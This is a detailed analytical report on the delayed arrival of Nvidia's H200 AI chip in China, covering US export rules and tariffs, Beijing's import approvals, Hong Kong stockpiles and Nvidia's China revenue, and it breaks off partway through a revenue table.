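# Chinese AI chips and the late arrival of Nvidia's H200 in China

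## The H200, export licenses and the claim that the chip came too late

The H200 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2024. US export rules kept it out of China until December 2025, when President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Almost none arrived for the next eight months because the Chinese government withheld its own approval, and the first sizeable batches reached Chinese companies only in August 2026. By then China was making its own AI chips, chiefly at the telecommunications and electronics company Huawei, and several commentators concluded that Nvidia had missed its chance. Whether they are right also matters to the US government, which has restricted the supply of such chips since 2022 to slow the development of Chinese AI.

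### What the chip does

Processors like the H200 are called accelerators, or AI chips. An AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times for each word of output. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor, and it handles the numbers in rectangular blocks called matrices.

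Buyers pay for memory as well as fast arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory beside the processor before it can multiply anything. According to NVIDIA, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.8 terabytes from it per second. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips.

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits in the H200's memory. To write one word for one user, the chip must read all 140 gigabytes, which takes about 29 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per weight, takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. An operator can make better use of them by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

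Running a finished model for users in this way is called inference. Training comes earlier and sets the model's weights. The model processes enormous quantities of text in large batches, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that processing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, except in the opening stage when the model processes the user's prompt. Processing speed usually matters more in training because the chip does many calculations each time it reads the weights. A chip can therefore be poor at training but good at inference, and Nvidia built a business in China selling such a chip.

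Large models also need many chips at once, which must exchange data. Epoch AI points out that if the links between them are slow, the chips spend too much of a training run waiting for each other.

### How US regulators measure a chip

Export rules need a number that tells an official which chips require permission. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licenses, defines it this way:

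TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each of the multiplied numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

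The H200 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to a footnote, this is "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip gains speed by skipping weights that are zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, which include the zeros, so the relevant speed is half that, or about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. (At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same.) This is more than three times the TPP of 4,800 at which the 2023 rule begins to require a license.

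TPP is a rough measure. It leaves out memory and counts a 4-bit operation as exactly half an 8-bit one, which can mislead when comparing chips from different generations. By IFP's figures, the GB300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's Hopper generation, has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits, and in 2025 developers still trained most models at 16 bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for the H200, caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

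### From the 2022 controls to the H20

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It said it was concerned that models trained on such chips could help China design weapons and surveillance systems. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing the data exchange, as it did with the H800, a version of the H100, its leading chip at the time.

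A year later BIS closed that route. It dropped link speed as a test, according to National Law Review, and explained that chips under the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the changes were meant to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the power of one restricted chip.

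Nvidia then designed the H20. IFP puts its speed at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H200's and just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's tests for weaker chips begins. IFP still rates the H20 as highly competitive for its price in some inference work. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of the chips, which brought Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, rushed to buy H20s to run them.

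On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export license as well, and five days later it said the requirement would stay indefinitely. Nvidia first estimated a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In May it booked a charge of $4.5 billion, nearly as much as its $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Washington had assumed China could not make AI chips and called the assumption "clearly wrong", according to Inquirer's *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*. Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but his view has since become common.

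The US government reversed itself in July 2025 and said it would license the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that officials expected 15% of the revenue in return, though they had published no regulation requiring it, and that Nvidia had dropped China from its sales forecast. But Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and according to Brookings, Nvidia stopped making it. In November the Trump administration decided not to allow exports of a version of the newer Blackwell chips, but it approved the H200 a month later.

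### Two governments, two permissions

Since the H20 affair, Nvidia accelerators have needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to reach data centers in mainland China. BIS grants Nvidia a license to export controlled chips to a named buyer, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, gives the buyer approval to import them.

Officials and journalists describe both the US and Chinese approval processes as "case-by-case", but the phrase means different things in the two countries. In the US rules, it is a standard of review. Until January 2026, BIS examined applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review removes that presumption for chips below the new ceilings but does not guarantee approval. In China, the phrase means that the NDRC must approve every purchase, as Tom's Hardware's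 *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains.

Press reports often conflate the US export license with the Chinese import approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, refers to the Chinese approval. A week later, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) attributed the same deliveries to a new US license. The chips needed both, but the dates show that the Chinese approval was the one missing. By the middle of May 2026, Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, and TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had arrived. They arrived after Beijing loosened its position in the summer.

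### The argument, step by step

Luke James's article appeared in Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, on August 21, 2026. Its headline declares it "already too late for Nvidia", with Chinese-made chips cornering the market as the country seeks independence in semiconductors. Set out as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Chinese chips already hold the Chinese market.
2. Beijing means to keep it that way.
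3. So Nvidia cannot recover its position in China.

Other writers add that Washington has therefore lost leverage, the ability to change what China can do or chooses to do by granting or withholding something it wants. The Brookings commentary makes the strongest claim, that the game is over and the United States has lost. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) more cautiously describes a shifting balance between American export leverage and China's push to depend less on foreign chips.

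#### Do Chinese chips hold the market?

When a government blocks a seller's imports, that seller's market share falls toward zero regardless of what buyers prefer. A high share for Chinese chips in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of their appeal. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that they will take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year, and it also points to the government's active encouragement.

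A large share of sales also does not mean that supply meets demand. IFP argued in December 2025 that China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies, so American chips would add to the country's computing power with little effect on sales of Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. If those estimates are even roughly right, Chinese chips could make up 90% of sales and still leave unmet demand that Nvidia could supply.

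Counts of chips delivered, weighted by computing power, would support the premise, especially alongside signs that buyers can get as many Chinese chips as they want. Long waits for Huawei's products or large orders for the H200 whenever the NDRC allowed them would be evidence against it. Neil Shah, a partner at a market research firm, expected such orders. He said in Counterpoint Research's *Chinese companies are ramping up homegrown AI chips* (2026) that China's big cloud companies "simply cannot afford to wait" and would welcome the H200. He made this forecast in May, before anyone in China could act on it.

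#### Does Beijing mean to keep Nvidia out?

The conclusion about Nvidia depends more on this premise than on any market share, because an import ban works even against a better product. Brookings cites a precedent from the early 2000s, when Chinese authorities refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, even though merchants got worse service from the national network, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and gave Mastercard a license in 2020. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up.

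The card network is a good example of official patience, but the comparison with chips is weaker on supply. A payment network can grow about as fast as it can buy ordinary computers, while Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines. A long shortage of chips might hurt Beijing more than a clumsy card network did.

Beijing relaxed its position somewhat in July 2026. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the purpose was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the drive for self-sufficiency continued. Small approvals that were limited to training and declined as Chinese production grew would support that interpretation. It would be in serious doubt if approvals grew from quarter to quarter, or if the NDRC let companies use H200s on the mainland for everyday inference. The NDRC's approvals are better evidence on this question than officials'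 statements about self-reliance.

#### Was it a matter of timing?

The claim that the H200 came too late implies that an earlier license would have worked. Chinese companies bought H20s freely in 2024, and the authorities turned against that chip only after Washington banned it and then reversed the ban. This suggests that Beijing had not always intended to exclude Nvidia, so the timing could have mattered. Brookings attributes much of China's resistance to the H200 to this episode, saying Chinese officials concluded that the United States could later cut off any chip it licensed and that they could not build a national industry on the H200.

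An earlier Tom's Hardware article describes a slower process, in which each month without Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies more time to move to domestic ones. Much of the work of moving is rewriting software. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN, so a company that has paid its engineers to rewrite its programs for CANN has less reason to return to Nvidia.

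If distrust is the main obstacle, a US commitment that Beijing found credible might still reopen the market, but if the main obstacle is the software work, Chinese companies would order few H200s even with the NDRC's approval. Nvidia's accounts do not yet show which explanation is right. The Next Web reported that the first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of $89 billion in quarterly data-center revenue, and that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-center revenue from China. Because Beijing is rationing imports, however, those figures are weak evidence of what companies would buy if they could.

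IFP expected Hopper chips to stay useful for training leading models throughout 2026, though the work would cost about 50% more than on Blackwell. The eight-month delay therefore took up a good part of the time when the H200 was most useful.

Whether Nvidia can regain its position in China also depends on what "position" means. Huang has put Nvidia's former share of the Chinese market at 95%, and a return to that level looks very unlikely under almost any assumptions. But a fifth of what he called a $50 billion opportunity would still be $10 billion.

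#### Has Washington lost leverage?

Washington can keep its leverage even if Nvidia loses its sales in China. If Chinese chips fall far short of what Chinese AI companies want, withholding American ones still holds those companies back. By the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, Chinese chipmakers will not be able to match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029, so withholding that many in 2026 would hurt Chinese AI companies.

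Using the chips as a bargaining counter is harder, because Beijing has to want them. Chinese companies may want the H200 badly, but the government negotiates, and it spent the first half of 2026 turning down chips that Washington had already licensed. Brookings cites the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that export controls on chips were not a major topic when Trump met President Xi Jinping in May.

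The claim that the United States has lost its leverage would be stronger if Chinese developers kept pace with American ones without using American chips, either at home or rented in data centers abroad, and if Beijing continued to offer nothing for access to them. A Chinese concession in exchange for chips would count against the claim, as would a lag in Chinese models attributable to a shortage of computing power. Although Brookings describes the game as lost, it puts Chinese models months behind the American frontier and blames the limits that export controls place on computing power.

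## The licenses that moved almost no chips, December 2025 to July 2026

President Trump announced on Truth Social on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would collect a 25% fee on the sales, up from the 15% it had proposed in August for the H20. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that Trump did not specify how many chips could be sold or under what conditions, and that Beijing had already told Chinese companies not to use American technology.

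Officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing. According to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump judged the security risk to be low because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. After China turned down the H20, the White House hoped the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to let it in, according to Albergotti's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025). So the administration had reason to know from the start that China might block the H200 even if the United States allowed its sale.

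For five weeks the announcement changed nothing in law, and BIS went on presuming that it would refuse such sales.

### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, reaches roughly three quarters of each limit. The rule also names AMD's MI325X. Only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule can qualify, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20 under earlier rules.

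The exporter then has to certify a long list of things, and an application without the certificates falls back under the presumption of denial.

Some of the conditions limit how many chips Nvidia can send. The total computing power of the H200s it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the H200s it has shipped to American customers, counted from the first US sale to the date of the application. Nvidia would need to have shipped four million H200s in the United States before it could fill orders for two million. As American buyers move to Blackwell, the US total grows more slowly, and the cap becomes closer to a fixed quota.

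Nvidia must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Quartz reported in January that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock against Chinese orders for more than two million, and had asked its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, about making more. Most of the orders therefore depended on new production, so the rule could have seriously constrained sales.

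The checks on buyers exclude military and intelligence users and any work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. They also cover people who use the chips remotely. The buyer must explain how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on them to a user not named in the application without BIS's agreement. The list of remote users could be very long for a company like Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates, but much of the information in them comes from the buyer.

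Finally, an independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. It confirms the chip's processing speed, memory and the speed of its links to other chips, which should stop an exporter from sending a faster chip under the H200's name. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

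The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year.

### How Washington collects its 25%

The favorable review applies only to exports from the United States. As Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out, BIS still presumes denial when somebody ships the same chips to China from another country. Since the factories are in Taiwan, this forces an H200 to make a detour:

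1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and an importer brings it into the United States.
2. The importer pays a 25% tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the batch.
4. Nvidia or a licensed distributor exports the chip to a named Chinese buyer.
5. Chinese customs lets it in, if Beijing has approved the order.

US law does not let the government charge a fee on exports, Reuters reported in May, so it collects a tariff at the second step, when the chip enters the United States. The White House's January 14 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed the tariff from the following day. It relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

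The tariff's details fit the China trade much better than they fit its stated reason, American dependence on foreign chips. The White House's annex limits the tariff to chips in two narrow ranges. The first covers chips with a processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second, around 21,000 and 6,000, appears to be meant for the MI325X. Chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, industry, consumer products and public bodies are exempt. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, this leaves a narrow set of imports "not intended for use in the United States".

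The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Otherwise, Nvidia might have recovered the money once the chips left for China. Chinese companies had placed orders at about $27,000 per chip, so the tariff would be about $6,750 per chip if the customs value matched that price. Unlike the 15% that officials had wanted from H20 sales, this charge had a written legal basis.

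However, the detour made the chips harder to sell in Beijing. Reuters' sources described unease there that someone might tamper with the chips or add hidden vulnerabilities while they were in the United States.

### Beijing's block and its conditional approvals

Chinese officials began holding back purchases before BIS published its rule. They called an emergency meeting soon after Trump's announcement. By early January they were asking technology companies to pause their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Nvidia was still telling Chinese customers that it hoped to ship before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, provided Beijing agreed.

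Beijing tightened its position on January 13, the day BIS announced the rule. Officials summoned companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told their agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials gave no reasons. They may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or to have something to trade in talks with Washington, or they may not have made up their minds. They were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

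Two weeks later, on January 28, Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reported that the three companies could buy more than 400,000 chips between them and that others were queuing for approval. DeepSeek got the same permission within days. But the approvals came with conditions that the NDRC was still writing, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Huang said on January 29 that Nvidia had not heard of any approval. One source said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet placing orders.

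MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that one term would require companies to buy 30 Chinese chips for every 70 from Nvidia. If the ratio counts units, buyers of 400,000 H200s would have to buy about 170,000 Chinese chips. Such a condition would give the internet companies much of what they wanted while guaranteeing sales for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The NDRC clears each order separately, so a company with approval in principle still could not bring chips through customs.

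When Beijing conditionally approved 400,000 chips in January, the US had apparently not licensed any of them. Nvidia said in a late February filing that the US government had granted a license that month for "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China, according to a March report carried by LexisNexis. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on February 24 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

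In March, US officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the same limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). But Huang said that month that Nvidia had clearance from both governments and was restarting H200 production. A source at a Chinese company confirmed that Nvidia was inviting purchase orders but did not know whether Beijing had given its final approval.

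In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in the domestic industry. Nvidia said it had received orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. Even Congress lacked clear American figures, and on May 5 Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick how many chips the Commerce Department had licensed and how many Nvidia had shipped, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reports.

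On May 14, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. They could buy from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. The combined limit for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance was 225,000, little more than half of what Beijing had conditionally approved for them in January. But the limit had no practical effect yet, because Nvidia had not delivered any chips.

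One of Reuters' sources said the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of changes on the American side, though it was unclear what had changed. Another said pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them strictly. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security, and officials across the government were looking for dependencies on foreign technology.

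Shipments had begun by July, but Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been very few and that the quantity was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. A day later Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that Washington had extended licenses to more buyers. Deliveries barely rose as the US issued more licenses, which is good evidence that by summer something other than American licensing was holding them back.

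### Did the two governments' terms contradict each other?

Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* explains the standstill differently. It says the US licenses required Chinese buyers to use the H200 only inside China, while Chinese regulators told companies to use foreign chips only in their operations abroad, so no company could have obeyed both.

The article is a weak source, since it dates the ten licenses to December 2025, before the rule that made them possible. But the rule does give some support to its account of the American side. Case-by-case review covers only users located in China or Macau. When a Chinese-owned company wants the chips for a data center in, say, Malaysia, BIS still presumes denial. BIS reinforced this in the spring with guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses too, which Quartz (2026) covered on May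 31. The rule does not explicitly order buyers to keep their H200s in China, but a buyer that wanted them elsewhere would have needed a separate license that it was unlikely to get. Individual licenses may be stricter, but BIS does not publish them.

Evidence for the Chinese half came later. Reuters' May report mentions guidance to hold back but no instruction to use the chips abroad. In August, when the first sizeable deliveries arrived, James reported that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. (James puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips, where Reuters had 75,000.)

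However, "outside the mainland" could include Hong Kong, which US export rules have treated as part of China since 2020. Kessler's testimony covered shipments to both China and Hong Kong. A Hong Kong data center with enough space and power might therefore have satisfied both governments. The conflict was probably real for companies that hoped to put H200s in Southeast Asia, but it is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the customs block and the NDRC's unfinished conditions would have stopped the chips anyway.

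### Orders and black-market prices

Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200 in early 2026, but their orders probably overstate how many they wanted. They ordered more than two million chips at about $27,000 each, worth at least $54 billion in total, more than Huang's $50 billion estimate of China's whole AI market for the year. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, and these buyers were competing for a stock of 700,000 chips.

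Black-market prices are in some ways better evidence, because they indicate what the chips were worth to a buyer who could not wait. In January, while Chinese customs held H200s at the border, resellers offered eight-chip servers for about $330,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, which cites the South China Morning Post. That works out at about $41,000 per chip, 50% above Nvidia's list price for China. The list price therefore works out at about $27,500 per chip, close to the price in the official orders.

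Companies considering these offers could have bought Chinese chips legally, yet some were at least tempted to pay a 50% premium for an illegally imported H200. This suggests that domestic chips had not already made the H200 unnecessary. But the evidence consists of asking prices and inquiries, with no count of completed sales, and part of the premium must have compensated smugglers for their risk. A few desperate buyers can also push up the price in a small market. The figures date from January, so they cannot show whether demand weakened during the spring as companies moved more of their work to Chinese chips.

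### Who was stopping the chips

The common account, that Washington allowed H200 sales in December 2025 and Beijing then blocked them, fits the later months better than the earlier ones.

| Period | Position in Washington | Position in Beijing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sales announced, but denial still presumed | No import approval | Both |
| January 2026 | New rule in force, no known license | Customs block, then conditional approvals | Both |
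| February | First license, for "small amounts" | Conditions unfinished | Both |
| March | Limit per buyer under discussion | Final approval uncertain | Unclear |
| April | No public count of licenses | Purchases not allowed, according to Lutnick | Probably Beijing |
| May and June | About ten licensed buyers | Guidance to hold back | Beijing |
| First half of July | More licensed buyers | Very few chips admitted | Beijing |

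Lutnick and Kessler had an interest in blaming Beijing, since their department was issuing the licenses, but Reuters' sources gave much the same account in May. It is uncertain how much Washington's slow start hurt Nvidia's chances. If the US government had issued large licenses in late January, when Beijing was willing to approve 400,000 chips on conditions, some chips might have arrived before attitudes hardened in the spring, or the NDRC's terms might have held them up anyway.

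After the May summit, Trump said that China had not bought the H200 "because they chose not to", according to Brookings. His statement does not distinguish between the companies, which had ordered the chips, and the government, which kept them out. A company without H200s trains its models more slowly and risks falling behind its competitors. The government has to weigh these harms against the sales that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose if it let the H200 in, and against the danger that Washington might cut off the supply again. The companies could argue their case, but they had no obvious way to get the chips if customs would not release them.

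The buyers could refuse an approval whose terms they disliked, and in January some seem to have hesitated for that reason, but they could not improve the terms. The larger deliveries that began in August went to companies that had been asking for the chips since the previous winter. Beijing's position had changed in the meantime.

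## The deliveries of August 2026 and Nvidia's halt in November

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. The technology publication The Information reported that the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a Reuters summary in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was less than half of what Beijing had conditionally approved for three companies in January.

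The first sizeable deliveries came within weeks. The Financial Times reported on August 18, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other Chinese companies could soon get similar batches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of the story.

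Ten thousand H200s are enough for serious training work, but the number is modest for 2026. Each AI "gigafactory" that the European Union plans to build is meant to hold at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). The United States allowed each buyer 75,000 chips, or up to 100,000 according to the Financial Times, so ByteDance and Tencent had received only 10% to 13% of their allowances. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* notes that Washington may have raised the limit when it licensed more buyers in July, but that nobody had documented an increase.

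### Did the chips reach the mainland?

The August reports disagree about where the chips went. Reuters' summary of the Financial Times story says that China let small batches into the mainland, and Tom's Hardware describes the same deliveries as the first meaningful movement of H200s across the border. The Next Web stresses Beijing's instruction to keep the hardware outside the mainland and suggests that the chips might have gone no further than Hong Kong.

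All three relied on the same Financial Times story, so they are not independent evidence for either account. Both accounts could also be true if Beijing let a first batch of about 10,000 chips per company into the mainland and wanted the rest of each company's allowance to stay in Hong Kong.

Reuters' reporting in November supports that reading. Three people told the agency that China had let in some H200s over the previous months, and one of them said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Tens of thousands of H200s therefore probably reached the mainland, although the figure per company rests on very few anonymous sources. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent, Nvidia and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions.

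### Why Beijing steered the chips to Hong Kong

Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own customs border, so a company can bring H200s into the city without the import approval it would need on the mainland. But the US government treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a license to sell to a Chinese buyer can cover a delivery there. The Next Web suggests that a Hong Kong data center would have been a loophole until May 31, when BIS issued its clarification on Chinese companies' foreign operations. That seems mistaken, because chips going to Hong Kong already needed a license.

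Hong Kong was also a practical choice. The Next Web reports that more than half of China's chip imports already pass through the city, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026. Engineers on the mainland can use chips in a Hong Kong data center remotely.

Beijing's stated aim was to support Chinese chipmakers, according to the Financial Times. Keeping Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong only partly serves that aim, because companies that train models there need fewer Chinese chips. But the arrangement fits the division of labor that officials had described in July. A company can copy its training data to Hong Kong, train a model there, bring back the weights and run the model for its users on Chinese chips on the mainland. Beijing could also still admit the Nvidia chips quickly if it changed its mind.

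Hong Kong may not have enough electricity for the chips. Tom's Hardware said in a headline that the city "can't power them". Nvidia's own eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would need about 25 megawatts before cooling. A few data centers could supply that. Six hundred thousand chips would need about 750 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large power-station unit. Hong Kong could probably run the early batches, but a crowded city probably couldn't find power and space for most of ten companies' allowances.

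### The stock of waiting chips

In August, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. On November 6, Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong and, according to its two sources, awaiting shipment to the mainland. In the summer, regulators had instead suggested keeping the chips in Hong Kong. The companies may have lacked the power to run them there, or preferred to wait for Beijing to let the chips across the border.

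The August figure covers chips that Nvidia held in any location, while the November figure covers chips in Hong Kong under any owner, so the difference between them does not show that the stock grew by 100,000. If both figures refer to the same pool, Nvidia must have added chips faster than customers took them away. That is possible because Huang had said in March that the company was restarting production.

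The stock in Hong Kong was within the total that Washington had licensed by May but far above the Chinese limit. If Beijing meant to approve fewer than 200,000 chips, at least 400,000 of those in Hong Kong could not reach the mainland under the July policy, even if officials carried it out in full.

At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese companies had agreed to pay, 600,000 H200s would sell for about $16 billion. If the chips traveled through the United States, as the January rule requires for favorable review, someone had also paid roughly $4 billion in tariffs. A supplier would be unlikely to spend that much without firm orders, so either customers had committed to chips they could not yet use, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous people, is too high.

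Unsold H200s are a smaller risk to Nvidia than unsold H20s were, because the H200 is a standard product that Nvidia also sells outside China. Demand for it is falling, however, as buyers move to newer chips.

### Prices across the border

While the chips were still in Hong Kong, mainland buyers were paying more for the few they could find. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is more than $110,000 per chip. In January, resellers had offered such servers for about $330,000. Reuters also reported that small quantities of H200s had entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

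On October 21, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier in a public tender for two H200 cards at a lower price, 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The university is on the US Entity List, which names organizations that need special permission to receive American technology, so the cards are unlikely to have come through Nvidia's licensed sales. The tender result does not confirm that the supplier delivered them.

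These prices are two to four times those in the official orders, which suggests that mainland demand for the H200 was still well above supply ten months after Trump's announcement. The evidence has the same weaknesses as the black-market offers of January. Some of the increase may also reflect the general rise in memory and server prices during 2026, but that is unlikely to explain a tripling, because Nvidia's announced increase for servers was only a little over 15% and was due to begin in early 2027.

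### What Nvidia earned

Nvidia's accounts provide the only figures on these sales that don't rely on anonymous sources. In its filing for the quarter that ended on July 26, Nvidia (2026) reported that shipments of Hopper data center products to China made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion in data center revenue. In the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. Nvidia reported total data center revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter.

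| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $75.2 billion | No known deliveries | – |
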